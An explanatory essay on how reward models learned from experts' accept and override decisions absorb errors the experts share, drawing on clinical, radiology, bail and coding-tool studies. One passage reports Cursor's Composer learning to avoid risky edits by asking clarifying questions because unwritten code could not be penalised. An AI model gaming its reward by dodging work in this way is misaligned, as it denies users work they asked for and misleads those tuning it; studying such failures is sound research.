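# Shared expert error in reward models learned from accept and override decisions

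## What does a system learn when experts accept or override its advice?

Many AI systems advise experts, who can accept the advice or override it by changing or rejecting it. Hospital software suggests a drug, and the doctor prescribes it or picks another treatment. A coding tool proposes an edit, and the programmer keeps or dismisses it. Developers can use these decisions as training data, treating an acceptance as approval and an override as a preference for something else. They then fit a reward model to a large set of these decisions. The model scores how good each action is in a given situation, and the system recommends the action with the highest score.

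The method of learning a reward model from accept and override decisions comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to fit language models to the judgments of human raters. When many experts make the same mistake, called a shared error, the reward model learns it, and averaging over more decisions does not remove it. How a shared error enters the reward model depends on how the system interprets each decision.

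### Two accepts and one override

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The patient's primary care clinician receives a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first used for diabetes that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Guidelines recommend it. The same advice could go to any of three clinicians. An experienced internist checks kidney function and potassium, finds both in range and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows what the guidelines recommend but has never started a patient on the drug on his own, so he overrides the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts, as she does with 95% of the recommendations she sees.

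Two of the three clinicians accepted the advice, but only the internist weighed it. The nurse practitioner's override is evidence about his confidence and provides almost none about the drug. The third clinician would probably have accepted a bad recommendation too.

An override can reflect the clinic's payment contract as well as the patient. When insurers pay a fee for each service, a referral brings in billable visits and shifts some liability away from the primary care clinician, and nobody loses money if treatment starts late. If the clinic's income instead depends on patients reaching a health target, the same referral is a costly delay.

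To distinguish such cases, a system has to store more than whether the clinician accepted the advice. Singh and colleagues record seven things about each interaction: the patient's state, the recommendation, the response, the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the context (chiefly the payment contract) and a later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90. They reserve the outcome for a separate check on the finished model, an outcome anchor, and don't use it to fit the reward to the decisions.

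A clinician can accept, reject or modify a recommendation. Accepting means carrying it out, and rejecting means doing something else, related or not. Modifying falls in between, as when the clinician starts the drug but at half the suggested dose. Singh and colleagues regard a modification as the most informative response because it shows which action the clinician preferred, suggests that the recommendation was nearly right and indicates how to improve it. But it indicates how to improve the recommendation only if the clinician's change was better. If most clinicians underdose a drug out of habit, their modifications will favour doses that are too low.

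Another reason an accept is less informative than it looks is that a preference needs two options, and the clinician who accepts has named only one. Singh and colleagues pair the accepted recommendation with a default, which is the action expected without any advice. The record doesn't contain this default, so somebody has to supply it.

Accept and override decisions produce plenty of data. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. For chronic care, they estimate that a clinician with 200 patients answers 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and that 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months. These figures are rough, but even a tenth of that volume would average out a great deal of random inconsistency.

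### From choices to rewards

The usual bridge from choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in a form equivalent to this:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(a) − R(b)]))

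Suppose starting the drug has a reward of 2 and referring the patient has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a clinician starts the drug. With equal rewards the probability would be 0.5, and with a difference of 2 it would be about 0.88.

Training works backwards from decisions to rewards. If clinicians start the drug in 73 of 100 similar cases and refer in the other 27, the reward difference that makes those decisions most probable is the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Rewards of 12 and 11 would fit as well as rewards of 1 and 0. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons of this kind make only differences in reward identifiable, so even unlimited data would not determine the absolute level.

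If 73 of the 100 clinicians refer, for good reasons or bad, referral scores higher by the same margin. The formula allows for people sometimes choosing the worse option through inconsistency, but it has no term for a consistent pull towards it.

Singh and colleagues make one change to this standard machinery. They multiply the reward difference by a slope that rises with the clinician's capability, written κ (kappa), an estimate from 0 to 1 of how competent that clinician is in one domain, such as managing heart-failure drugs:

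β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Both constants are positive, so more capable clinicians are more reliable, which seems reasonable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, and keep the reward difference at 1. A clinician with κ = 0.2 has a slope of 0.9 and chooses the better action 71% of the time. A clinician with κ = 0.9 has a slope of 2.3 and chooses it 91% of the time.

During training, the same β also multiplies each decision's contribution to the fit, so decisions by experts with higher estimated capability count for more. This is called expertise weighting. With these numbers, one decision by the more capable clinician counts about two and a half times as much as one by the other.

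### Why weight by expertise at all?

The case for weighting rests on a failure that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which correct but difficult recommendations disappear because less capable experts override them. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians (70%) override correct advice to start the SGLT2 inhibitor. These 35 have a capability of about 0.2 in this domain, and they refer because they do not trust themselves to manage the drug. An unweighted model fitted to the 15 accepts and 35 overrides gives referral a reward 0.85 higher than the drug's. The system then stops recommending the drug, which harms patients whose clinicians could have managed it with some support.

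With expertise weighting, Singh and colleagues argue, the 15 capable clinicians carry dominant weight and the correct ranking returns. Whether it does depends on numbers that they leave open. Suppose the 15 have a capability of 0.9. With β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, their accepts add up to a weight of 34.5 and the overrides to 31.5, so the drug wins, barely. Lower β₁ to 1 and the totals become 21 and 24.5, and referral wins again. In general β₁ has to be more than about three times β₀ before the ranking flips. (Putting β inside the Bradley–Terry formula, rather than using it as a weight, gives the same threshold.)

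So a mild preference for expertise does not correct suppression bias in the motivating example. The weighting has to be steep enough for 15 people to outvote 35. Such steep weighting helps when the 15 are right, but it strengthens the error when the most capable experts share one, a failure that Singh and colleagues call amplification bias.

The example is also hard to reconcile with the formula. As long as β is positive and the drug is better, the Bradley–Terry probability of accepting it stays above one half, however low the clinician's capability. With the illustrative numbers, that probability is still 62% at κ = 0 and a reward difference of 1. In this model, low capability makes a clinician's choices noisier but cannot make a majority of clinicians prefer the worse action. A 70% override rate therefore requires something the equations leave out, either a private disincentive for the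 clinician, such as the fear of a mistake, or a mistaken belief about what the drug does.

If inexperienced clinicians can have such a push, experienced clinicians could in principle have one of their own, and the slope β cannot represent either.

Singh and colleagues give a second illustration, in which 15% of experienced internists override the recommendation, compared with 55% of mid-career and 80% of early-career nurse practitioners. They treat the internists' 15% as the signal about the drug and the rise from 15% to 80% as the signal about capability. This reading is sensible here because trials and guidelines support the drug, but the percentages alone don't justify it, since they would look the same if the internists were wrong.

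### Five reasons for an override

Weighting each clinician is too coarse, because the same clinician may override one recommendation for an excellent reason and the next for lack of time. Singh and colleagues therefore also sort the overrides into five types, each of which should change a different part of the system.

| Type of override | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What should change |
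|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that the record lacks, for example that the patient is not taking prescribed medicines | The system's description of the patient |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees, like an experienced internist who rejects the drug over a potassium level of 5.6 | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time or staff for it in this visit | Nothing; the case drops out of the preference data |
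| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence, such as a required sign-off from cardiology | The system's description of the context |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's capability; the system may also offer support |

In the heart-failure case, the nurse practitioner's referral belongs in the last row. A system that classifies it that way keeps recommending the drug and learns that he needs help with it, perhaps a dosing schedule and a list of blood tests.

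Clinicians do not label their overrides, so a classifier has to infer the type from indirect clues: how far the alternative departs from the recommendation, whether the clinician regularly overrides this kind of advice, how capable colleagues respond to it, and any reason the clinician selects. The classifier assigns a probability to each type. Reward training then gives judgment overrides full weight and capability overrides reduced weight, and it excludes workflow overrides.

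The table has a row for lack of skill but none for a capable clinician who has all the information, disagrees with the advice and is wrong. Such an override counts as a judgment override by any of the clues above, so it enters the reward model at full weight. The scheme also sorts only overrides, so when capable clinicians accept a bad recommendation because they share a false belief, the accept counts in the recommendation's favour.

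### How far the framework has come

Singh and colleagues say that their design grew out of work on a single live platform, but they report no experiment. They write that validation is under way and will appear separately, though no such report seems to be public as of early December 2026. The percentages in their examples are illustrations, and nobody outside the project can yet say how often suppression bias occurs or whether the weighting removes it.

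Employees of Altitude wrote the paper, and the company sells a platform that offers "performance insights" and "adaptive guidance" to organisations that employ clinicians. They also have a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation that such platforms record overrides in structured form from the first patient onwards. To their credit, they list several failures that the framework does not prevent, including amplification bias, and warn against treating the framework as a complete answer.

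Some evidence from a related task supports the idea that corrections need sorting before a model is trained on them. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) deals with clinicians' edits to AI-drafted clinical text, which resemble the modify response. Training on the raw edits could make the model's drafts worse. It helped to remove edits with undesirable properties, such as "ungrounded" edits, roughly those with no basis in the material available to the model.

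*Actionable Feedback* gives weaker support for the idea that edits can be sorted well. Its automatic tagger performed worse at separating personal edits, which reflect one clinician's taste, from global ones than at making other distinctions. The study also scored quality mainly by matching claims and terms against a reference text, which is an imperfect measure of clinical usefulness. Edits that reflect a bad habit common to most clinicians would presumably look global.

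### The same signal in coding tools

Outside medicine, learning from accepts and rejects is already routine at very large scale. The AI code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor released a version of Tab trained directly on programmers' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a simple scoring rule: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of an accept is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The real rule is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher.

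Tab uses accepts directly as its reward, without a fitted reward model, so it could learn to suppress correct edits that few programmers recognise. If only 20% of programmers recognise a correct edit as correct, showing it earns an average of 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.05, so the system would learn not to show it. Singh and colleagues suggest that a senior engineer's preference between two pieces of code should count for more than a junior's, but the published Tab rule counts every keypress equally.

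Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns user responses into rewards and can deliver a new version about every five hours. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The company noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. The effect resembled suppression bias in that the model began to avoid difficult work, but it was not suppression bias in the strict sense because users' competence played no part.

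GitHub trains the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant differently. During training, a large reasoning model grades candidate edits against criteria that the developers write and revise. GitHub uses user acceptance later, when it tests promising versions on a small share of real requests and decides which to release. After rejecting nearly thirty candidate versions over one summer, it released one with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor. A mistaken preference common to programmers would be less likely to affect the grader, though it could still influence which version is released.

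### When does it make sense to call experts wrong?

A programmer makes a mistake when she rejects a correct bug fix because she misreads it, but not when she rejects a suggestion because she dislikes its style, since it is her code. Both decisions appear in the training data as the same keystroke. To identify expert error, we need to know whether the expert was answering a question of preference or of fact.

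*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that people may have when they judge AI outputs. They may extend the designers' preferences to new cases, as when OpenAI screened the raters for its early InstructGPT model by their agreement with its researchers. They may provide evidence about something, in which case their judgments matter because of what they know. Or they may have authority to settle the question, in which case their judgments matter because of who they are, for example a representative sample of the people the system will affect. People who provide evidence can be mistaken about the facts, whereas people with authority can decide unwisely but do not misreport an independent standard where none exists.

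For Coyne, which role fits depends on what makes an answer correct. Whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community thinks. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a question on which human judgments are instead evidence about facts, which don't depend on what people think. The effect of an SGLT2 inhibitor on hospital admissions is also a factual question. But a clinician who overrides the advice out of respect for a patient's wish not to take another pill has not misjudged the drug.

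Weighting clinicians by expertise assumes the evidence view, because it makes sense if more capable clinicians are better at detecting something but very little sense if their votes are supposed to represent the public.

Singh and colleagues are less clear about the standard for judging expert error. They define an action's true reward as depending on both the patient and the payment contract, so a referral could be right under one contract and wrong under another. By that definition, a clinician who refers patients because referrals pay has made no error. Yet they also argue that a system trained in a clinic where referrals pay learns a reward out of line with patient outcomes, which is a criticism only if the standard is patient benefit. Patient benefit is the better standard, because otherwise a bad incentive would make a decision that is bad for the patient count as correct.

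For factual questions, Coyne allows designers to reduce many judgments to a single verdict, based on reasoning like that of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 51 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right more than 90% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

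## Why do experts make the same mistakes?

When experts err on the same cases, it is often because they share something, such as the evidence they read, how they are paid or the AI advice they see.

### Random error, individual bias and shared error

Suppose again that starting the SGLT2 inhibitor has a reward 1 higher than referring the patient. A clinician cannot see this difference directly and acts on a perceived one:

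perceived difference = 1 + shared error + individual bias + random error

Random error changes from one decision to the next, as when a clinician is in a hurry or misreads a potassium result, so it averages out over many decisions. An individual bias stays with the clinician. A doctor who once saw a patient react badly to a drug may avoid it for years, and recording more of her decisions won't remove that bias from the data. Individual biases do average out across many doctors, provided that they point in different directions. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 50 clinicians is typically off by about 0.14.

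Shared error remains after averaging across clinicians. If it is −1.5, the average perceived difference is −0.5 and most clinicians prefer to refer. Doubling the number of clinicians leaves the average at −0.5 and only increases the model's confidence in the wrong ranking. The error doesn't have to affect every clinician. If 60% have an error of −2.5 and the rest have none, the average still shifts by −1.5.

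### Experts who look at the same evidence

Experts in a field tend to read the same test results, and many learned to read them in the same way. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, ask how much agreement this produces. They start from an older formula by Clemen and Winkler for what a panel of experts is worth. If J experts' opinions all correlate with one another at ρ, the panel is worth as much as

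n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent experts. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.6, n is about 1.6. Adding more experts barely helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually high. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine reached it when they forecast the magazine's advertising pages, and studies of medical judgment found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79.

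In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted sum of cues, such as symptoms or test results, plus some noise. Agreement between experts depends on how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the experts' weights are, and how noisy their opinions are. The correlation between cues usually matters most. If weight, blood pressure and blood sugar rise and fall together, a doctor who relies mainly on weight and a doctor who relies mainly on blood sugar will rank patients in much the same order.

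Broomell and Budescu also simulated groups of 1,000 experts who agreed on which four of eight cues mattered most but combined the cues by very different rules. The choice of rule had little effect on how closely the experts' judgments agreed. So recruiting clinicians who combine information differently may add little independence if they all read the same chart.

In a test of the model, 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts estimated the value of anonymous players from four or five statistics. In the group whose statistics correlated most strongly (0.74 on average), the experts' estimates correlated at 0.88, compared with the model's prediction of 0.92. In the group whose statistics correlated least (0.27), the estimates correlated at 0.61, compared with a prediction of 0.60. The predictions fit well, but the test was small, with only 16 people in four groups.

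Two good doctors agree partly because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share an error. Broomell and Budescu calculated the minimum correlation that the accuracy of the cues would require by itself, and the agreement their model predicts was usually well above it. But they assume that the experts are unbiased, so their model explains why judgments are correlated, not why they would all be wrong in the same direction. Experts would also have to rely on a cue that misleads them about some kinds of patient for that to happen.

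### Chest pain in the emergency department

Emergency doctors appear to rely on such cues when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. The definitive test is catheterisation, an invasive procedure that shows whether a coronary artery is blocked, and doctors sometimes order an exercise stress test first. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked American hospital. They trained an algorithm on most of the patients to predict which tests would find a blockage, using 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit. They then compared its predictions for the remaining patients with what doctors did. Where the two disagreed, they checked what happened to the patient rather than assuming that the algorithm was right.

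Doctors tested many people who were predictably unlikely to benefit. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. Yet doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Among the untested patients with the very highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test once that risk reaches 2%.

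The doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognised it and thought these patients too frail for treatment. If they had recognised it, they would still have ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. Yet among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% went on to have an adverse event. Doctors also test more patients on some shifts than on others, which creates a natural experiment. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year.

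Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the doctors' errors by comparing the information that predicts a doctor's decision with the information that predicts a blockage. The model that best matched the decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of actual risk used 224. Doctors gave most of the 49 about the right weight, but they overweighted demographic details and symptoms, especially symptoms that people associate with a heart attack. At the same predicted risk, they tested patients with chest pain 16 percentage points more often than others. They also tested patients with shortness of breath more often than their risk justified, and patients with abdominal pain less often. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs.

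Training may explain part of this. Chest pain is the textbook symptom of a heart attack, and medical case reports typically open with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on the psychology suggestive, which seems right because they observed decisions but not the reasoning behind them.

For a reward model, the exact psychology matters less than the fact that the bias appears in pooled decisions. The quirks of individual doctors have largely cancelled out in such data. A model fitted to these decisions would therefore score a test too high for a patient with chest pain and too low for an equally endangered patient with abdominal pain. Nor is the problem confined to one hospital. In 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, 53% of tests were excessive, and the number of patients who wrongly went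 without a test was at least 18% of the number tested. (The Medicare data are less detailed, so these estimates are rougher.)

More experienced doctors did better. With each year since residency, they tested the lowest-risk patients a little less and the highest-risk patients a little more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving more weight to experienced doctors would have reduced this error. Weighting by expertise can help or harm, depending on the error.

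### Payment and working conditions

Experts can also share an error because they work under the same incentives. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor orders a test when the perceived risk exceeds a threshold. A fee for each test lowers that threshold for every patient, which leads to too many tests but never too few. The hospital they studied had both problems, so fees alone cannot explain them. Pressure to test less would not have corrected the misjudgments. Doctors tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients in the lowest-testing shifts, compared with 32.3% in the highest-testing shifts, and testing of low-risk patients fell by a similar proportion.

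Payment could still shape habits over time, such as referring heart-failure patients where each visit earns a fee. Singh and colleagues argue that the contract affects care through the organisation. They do not think clinicians weigh the fee for each patient, and a doctor who sees one patient under each type of contract will almost certainly treat both alike. But a clinic that depends on income from referrals has little reason to set up what a primary care clinician needs to start the drug, such as dosing protocols, a schedule of blood tests and a pharmacist to consult. New clinicians learn to refer because nobody has set up another way of working.

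After some years, this can produce a board-certified internist who is able to start the drug but still refers every such patient. Singh and colleagues describe her as high in "execution capability", the skill to carry out a treatment, and low in "alignment capability", the habit of aiming at the best outcome for the patient. But their formula weights decisions by a single number, κ, so her referrals will count heavily if κ mostly reflects her skill. They leave using two separate numbers to future work.

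An organisation with the opposite incentive can produce the opposite error. Singh and colleagues imagine one that has trained its clinicians to refer patients too rarely. They offer no data on either habit, but the idea fits how cardiologists tend to change their practice when they move to another hospital.

Working conditions might more directly affect the judgment of people who compare language-model answers for a living. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distress changes what raters prefer. For example, raters under strain might come to favour answers that offer immediate, strong emotional reassurance over more measured ones.

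Suppose that rested raters choose the more reassuring of two answers 40% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply two thirds of the labels, the reassuring answer wins 60% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher. This can happen even if the raters never talk to each other and are strained on different days, as long as strain is common and pushes their choices in the same direction. If raters also tend to be strained at the same times, the effective number of raters shrinks, as in the formula for correlated experts.

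This is still a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study but no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and much less comes from those who rank ordinary answers. The two groups may overlap, since vendors can move workers between the two kinds of task.

### When everyone sees the same wrong advice

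Misleading symptoms and bad incentives can lead experts to make the same mistakes even if they have never used an AI system. An AI adviser can add to these shared errors by giving the same wrong advice to everyone who sees a certain kind of case. Experts may follow that advice because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions even when one's own judgment or other evidence contradicts them.

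In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, in 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

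Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion. But the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong, and expertise weighting gives their decisions the most weight. The experiment was small, and nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary practice.

Experts may make the same mistakes partly because AI suggestions affect where they look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Without the AI, different readers would presumably have missed different cancers,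 but a false all-clear makes them more likely to miss the same ones. Each time a reader accepts a false all-clear, that decision enters the training data as approval.

Experts may also follow advice because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in how Kentucky judges set bail, the conditions for release before trial. Judges could already see whether a statistical tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a court officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

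Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the law took effect. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The estimate is a range because Albright adjusted for another change the law made. It required judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors on the tool's list, although a "low risk" rating would have given judges almost no new information about them.

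The recommendation should have changed very little if it had mattered only as information. Albright attributes its effect to liability, because a judge who releases somebody on the state's recommendation can share the blame if that person is arrested again.

The legislature's choice of cut-off therefore mattered a great deal. Before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in 32% of cases, while the law recommended doing so in 90% of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at a risk score of 4 instead of 14. Greater leniency may well have been the better policy, and only later outcomes can show whether the judges who overrode the recommendation were right. But a badly chosen cut-off could have changed judges' decisions across the state just as easily.

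McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of pressure. In their model, a recommendation acts as a default, and a decision-maker who departs from it and turns out to be wrong pays an extra price. Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant has a cost of 1 and releasing one who commits a crime has a cost of 3. A judge who weighs only these costs releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less:

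1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

Now add a personal cost of 2 for releasing somebody against the algorithm's advice and being wrong. The threshold falls to about 17%:

1 / (1 + 3 + 2) ≈ 0.17

A judge who puts the risk at 20%, after taking the algorithm's advice into account, jails a defendant she would otherwise have released. Her estimate of the risk has not changed, but a system that learns from her decision would count it as approval of the advice. Every judge who sees that recommendation faces the same pressure to follow it. The pressure could come from fear of an audit or public criticism, or from an ordinary dislike of losses. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is unsure.

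### What overrides get right

Still, experts do not always do what the system recommends. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a tool shows call workers a risk score for each report of possible maltreatment, and the workers decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and the researchers could later work out the correct scores. The workers overrode the tool's recommendation more often when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

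The call workers had information that the score did not include, including what the caller had told them. In the scheme that Singh and colleagues propose, many of the workers' decisions would count as context overrides and improve the system's description of a case. A system that dismissed these overrides as noise would lose some of the best evidence of its faults. But independent information does not always prevent automation bias. The radiologists could see the mammogram and still usually accepted the wrong category.

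The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study also had information that the algorithm lacked. Taken at face value, the algorithm's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have found 2,738 blockages, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. The researchers consider this implausible. When they added ECG recordings to the algorithm's data for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients at highest risk.

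So the doctors had good reasons for not testing many of the patients who seemed high-risk, but they also missed some who were in real danger. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could establish this only because they had records of what later happened to the patients.

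## Can the decisions alone reveal an error that every expert shares?

Decisions can show that one expert differs from another, but an error that all of them share produces no such difference. Experts without that error could have made exactly the same decisions.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that every expert has the same bias b and adds independent random error with variance σ². If we average the judgments of n experts, the mean squared error of the result is

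b² + σ²/n

In the example of clinicians who undervalue the SGLT2 inhibitor, b is −1.5, so b² is 2.25. If the random error has variance σ² = 9, a single clinician's judgment has a mean squared error of 11.25. Averaging the judgments of 50 clinicians reduces this to 2.43, and averaging 5,000 reduces it to just over 2.25, but adding more clinicians can't bring it below 2.25.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this kind of limit as an equivalent number of independent experts. Their formula from the previous section, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], applies here if we treat the shared error as varying from one question to the next, with a typical size of 1.5. The correlation between the experts' errors, ρ, is then the shared fraction of a single expert's squared error, 2.25/11.25, or 0.2. Fifty such experts are equivalent to about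 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 5.

Even counting fifty clinicians with a shared bias as five independent experts gives their decisions too much weight when a system advises on the same drug every day. Independent experts could err in either direction, so their errors would partly cancel, but these clinicians all undervalue the drug for every patient.

Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts' opinions, which also agree when the experts are right. Calculating the correlation between the experts' errors requires knowing the right answers.

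Researchers know the correct answers for some tests of AI judges, which are language models that grade text in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, the judges found a contradiction where the answer key had none. Juries made up of a single model can be even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models, so a jury of any size is worth barely more than one independent judge.

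Accept and override decisions come without an answer key, so nobody can tell from them alone whether a unanimous answer is correct. Checking each label a second time has the same weakness, since both checks may reflect the same bias, as *JABER* (2026) points out.

### Why a shared error leaves no trace

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that this difficulty exists in principle as well as in practice. They consider annotators who compare pairs of answers from a language model. Each answer has or lacks some attribute, such as being long, and each annotator is biased for or against it. The annotator's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that the bias, which can be positive or negative, is added to the reward of any answer with the attribute.

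Their argument carries over to clinicians who choose between starting a drug and referring the patient. Write d for the true difference in reward between the drug and a referral, and θₖ (theta) for the bias of clinician k towards the drug. Then

P(clinician k starts the drug) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[d + θₖ]))

The probability depends only on the sum d + θₖ. Now add any constant c to the reward of the drug, and subtract the same c from every clinician's bias. The new sum is

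(d + c) + (θₖ − c) = d + θₖ

The constant cancels, so no clinician's probability changes. Here are two explanations of the same decisions by three clinicians, with c = −1.5:

| Explanation | True difference d | Biases of clinicians 1, 2 and 3 | Chance that each starts the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is better, and all three undervalue it | 1 | −1, −1.5, −2 | 50%, 38%, 27% |
| The drug is worse, and the three are right on average | −0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 50%, 38%, 27% |

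The system should recommend the drug if it is better and a referral if it is worse. Ten million decisions would be enough to estimate the three percentages almost exactly, but they wouldn't help determine whether the drug is better. Testing the model on decisions held back from training wouldn't help either, because both explanations predict those decisions equally well.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no bias term, which is equivalent to setting the shared bias to zero. Fitting it gives a reward difference of about −0.5 and a recommendation to refer, with no indication of the ambiguity.

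The decisions do determine how the clinicians differ. Under both explanations, clinician 1 leans towards the drug by 0.5 more than clinician 2. Ferrara and colleagues prove that all such differences are identifiable if shared comparisons link the annotators, directly or through a chain of others. (The same reasoning applies to two hospitals: their decisions can show that they differ, but not which one is right.)

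The linking condition is easier to meet in a labelling project, where several people judge the same pair of answers, than in a clinic, where usually one clinician decides for each patient. A clinical system therefore has to treat patients with similar records as the same case. If clinician 3's patients are frailer in some way the records omit, her apparent bias against the drug may be good judgment.

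Differences in capability might seem to offer a way out, since Singh and colleagues write that their learning problem is identifiable only when clinicians differ in capability. To see how far this helps, take the slopes of 0.9 and 2.3 from the earlier example, for a less capable and a more capable clinician. Suppose that the drug is better by 1 and that both clinicians also feel the same push of −1.5 against it, perhaps from fear of blame. In this model, the log-odds of starting the drug (the logarithm of the odds) equal the slope times the reward difference, plus the push:

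0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.6

2.3 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.8

So the less capable clinician starts the drug 35% of the time and the more capable one 69% of the time. The log-odds differ by 1.4, and so do the slopes. Dividing the difference in log-odds by the difference in slopes gives 1, the true reward difference. A system could therefore detect the shared error if it were given the slopes and the fact that the push was the same for both clinicians.

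But the decisions can't confirm that the push is the same for both clinicians. They would also choose the drug 35% and 69% of the time if it were no better than a referral, the less capable clinician undervalued it by 0.6, and the more capable one overvalued it by 0.8. And if the error is a false belief about the drug, the slope multiplies the sum of the error and the reward, so only that sum is identifiable, as before. Differences in capability are necessary for the method of Singh and colleagues but not sufficient. They acknowledge that, without an outside check, training could produce a reward that reflects the clinicians' collective bias.

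### Removing a bias that somebody has named

Ferrara and colleagues nevertheless removed much of a shared bias in their experiments. This does not contradict their theorem, because they used information that could not be learned from the votes. They specified which attribute to treat as a source of bias and how often the finished model should produce that attribute.

BA-DPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model on pairwise choices without fitting a separate reward model. It adds a bias term for each attribute that the developers declare. During training, the term absorbs some of the annotators' preference for that attribute, so less of it enters the language model.

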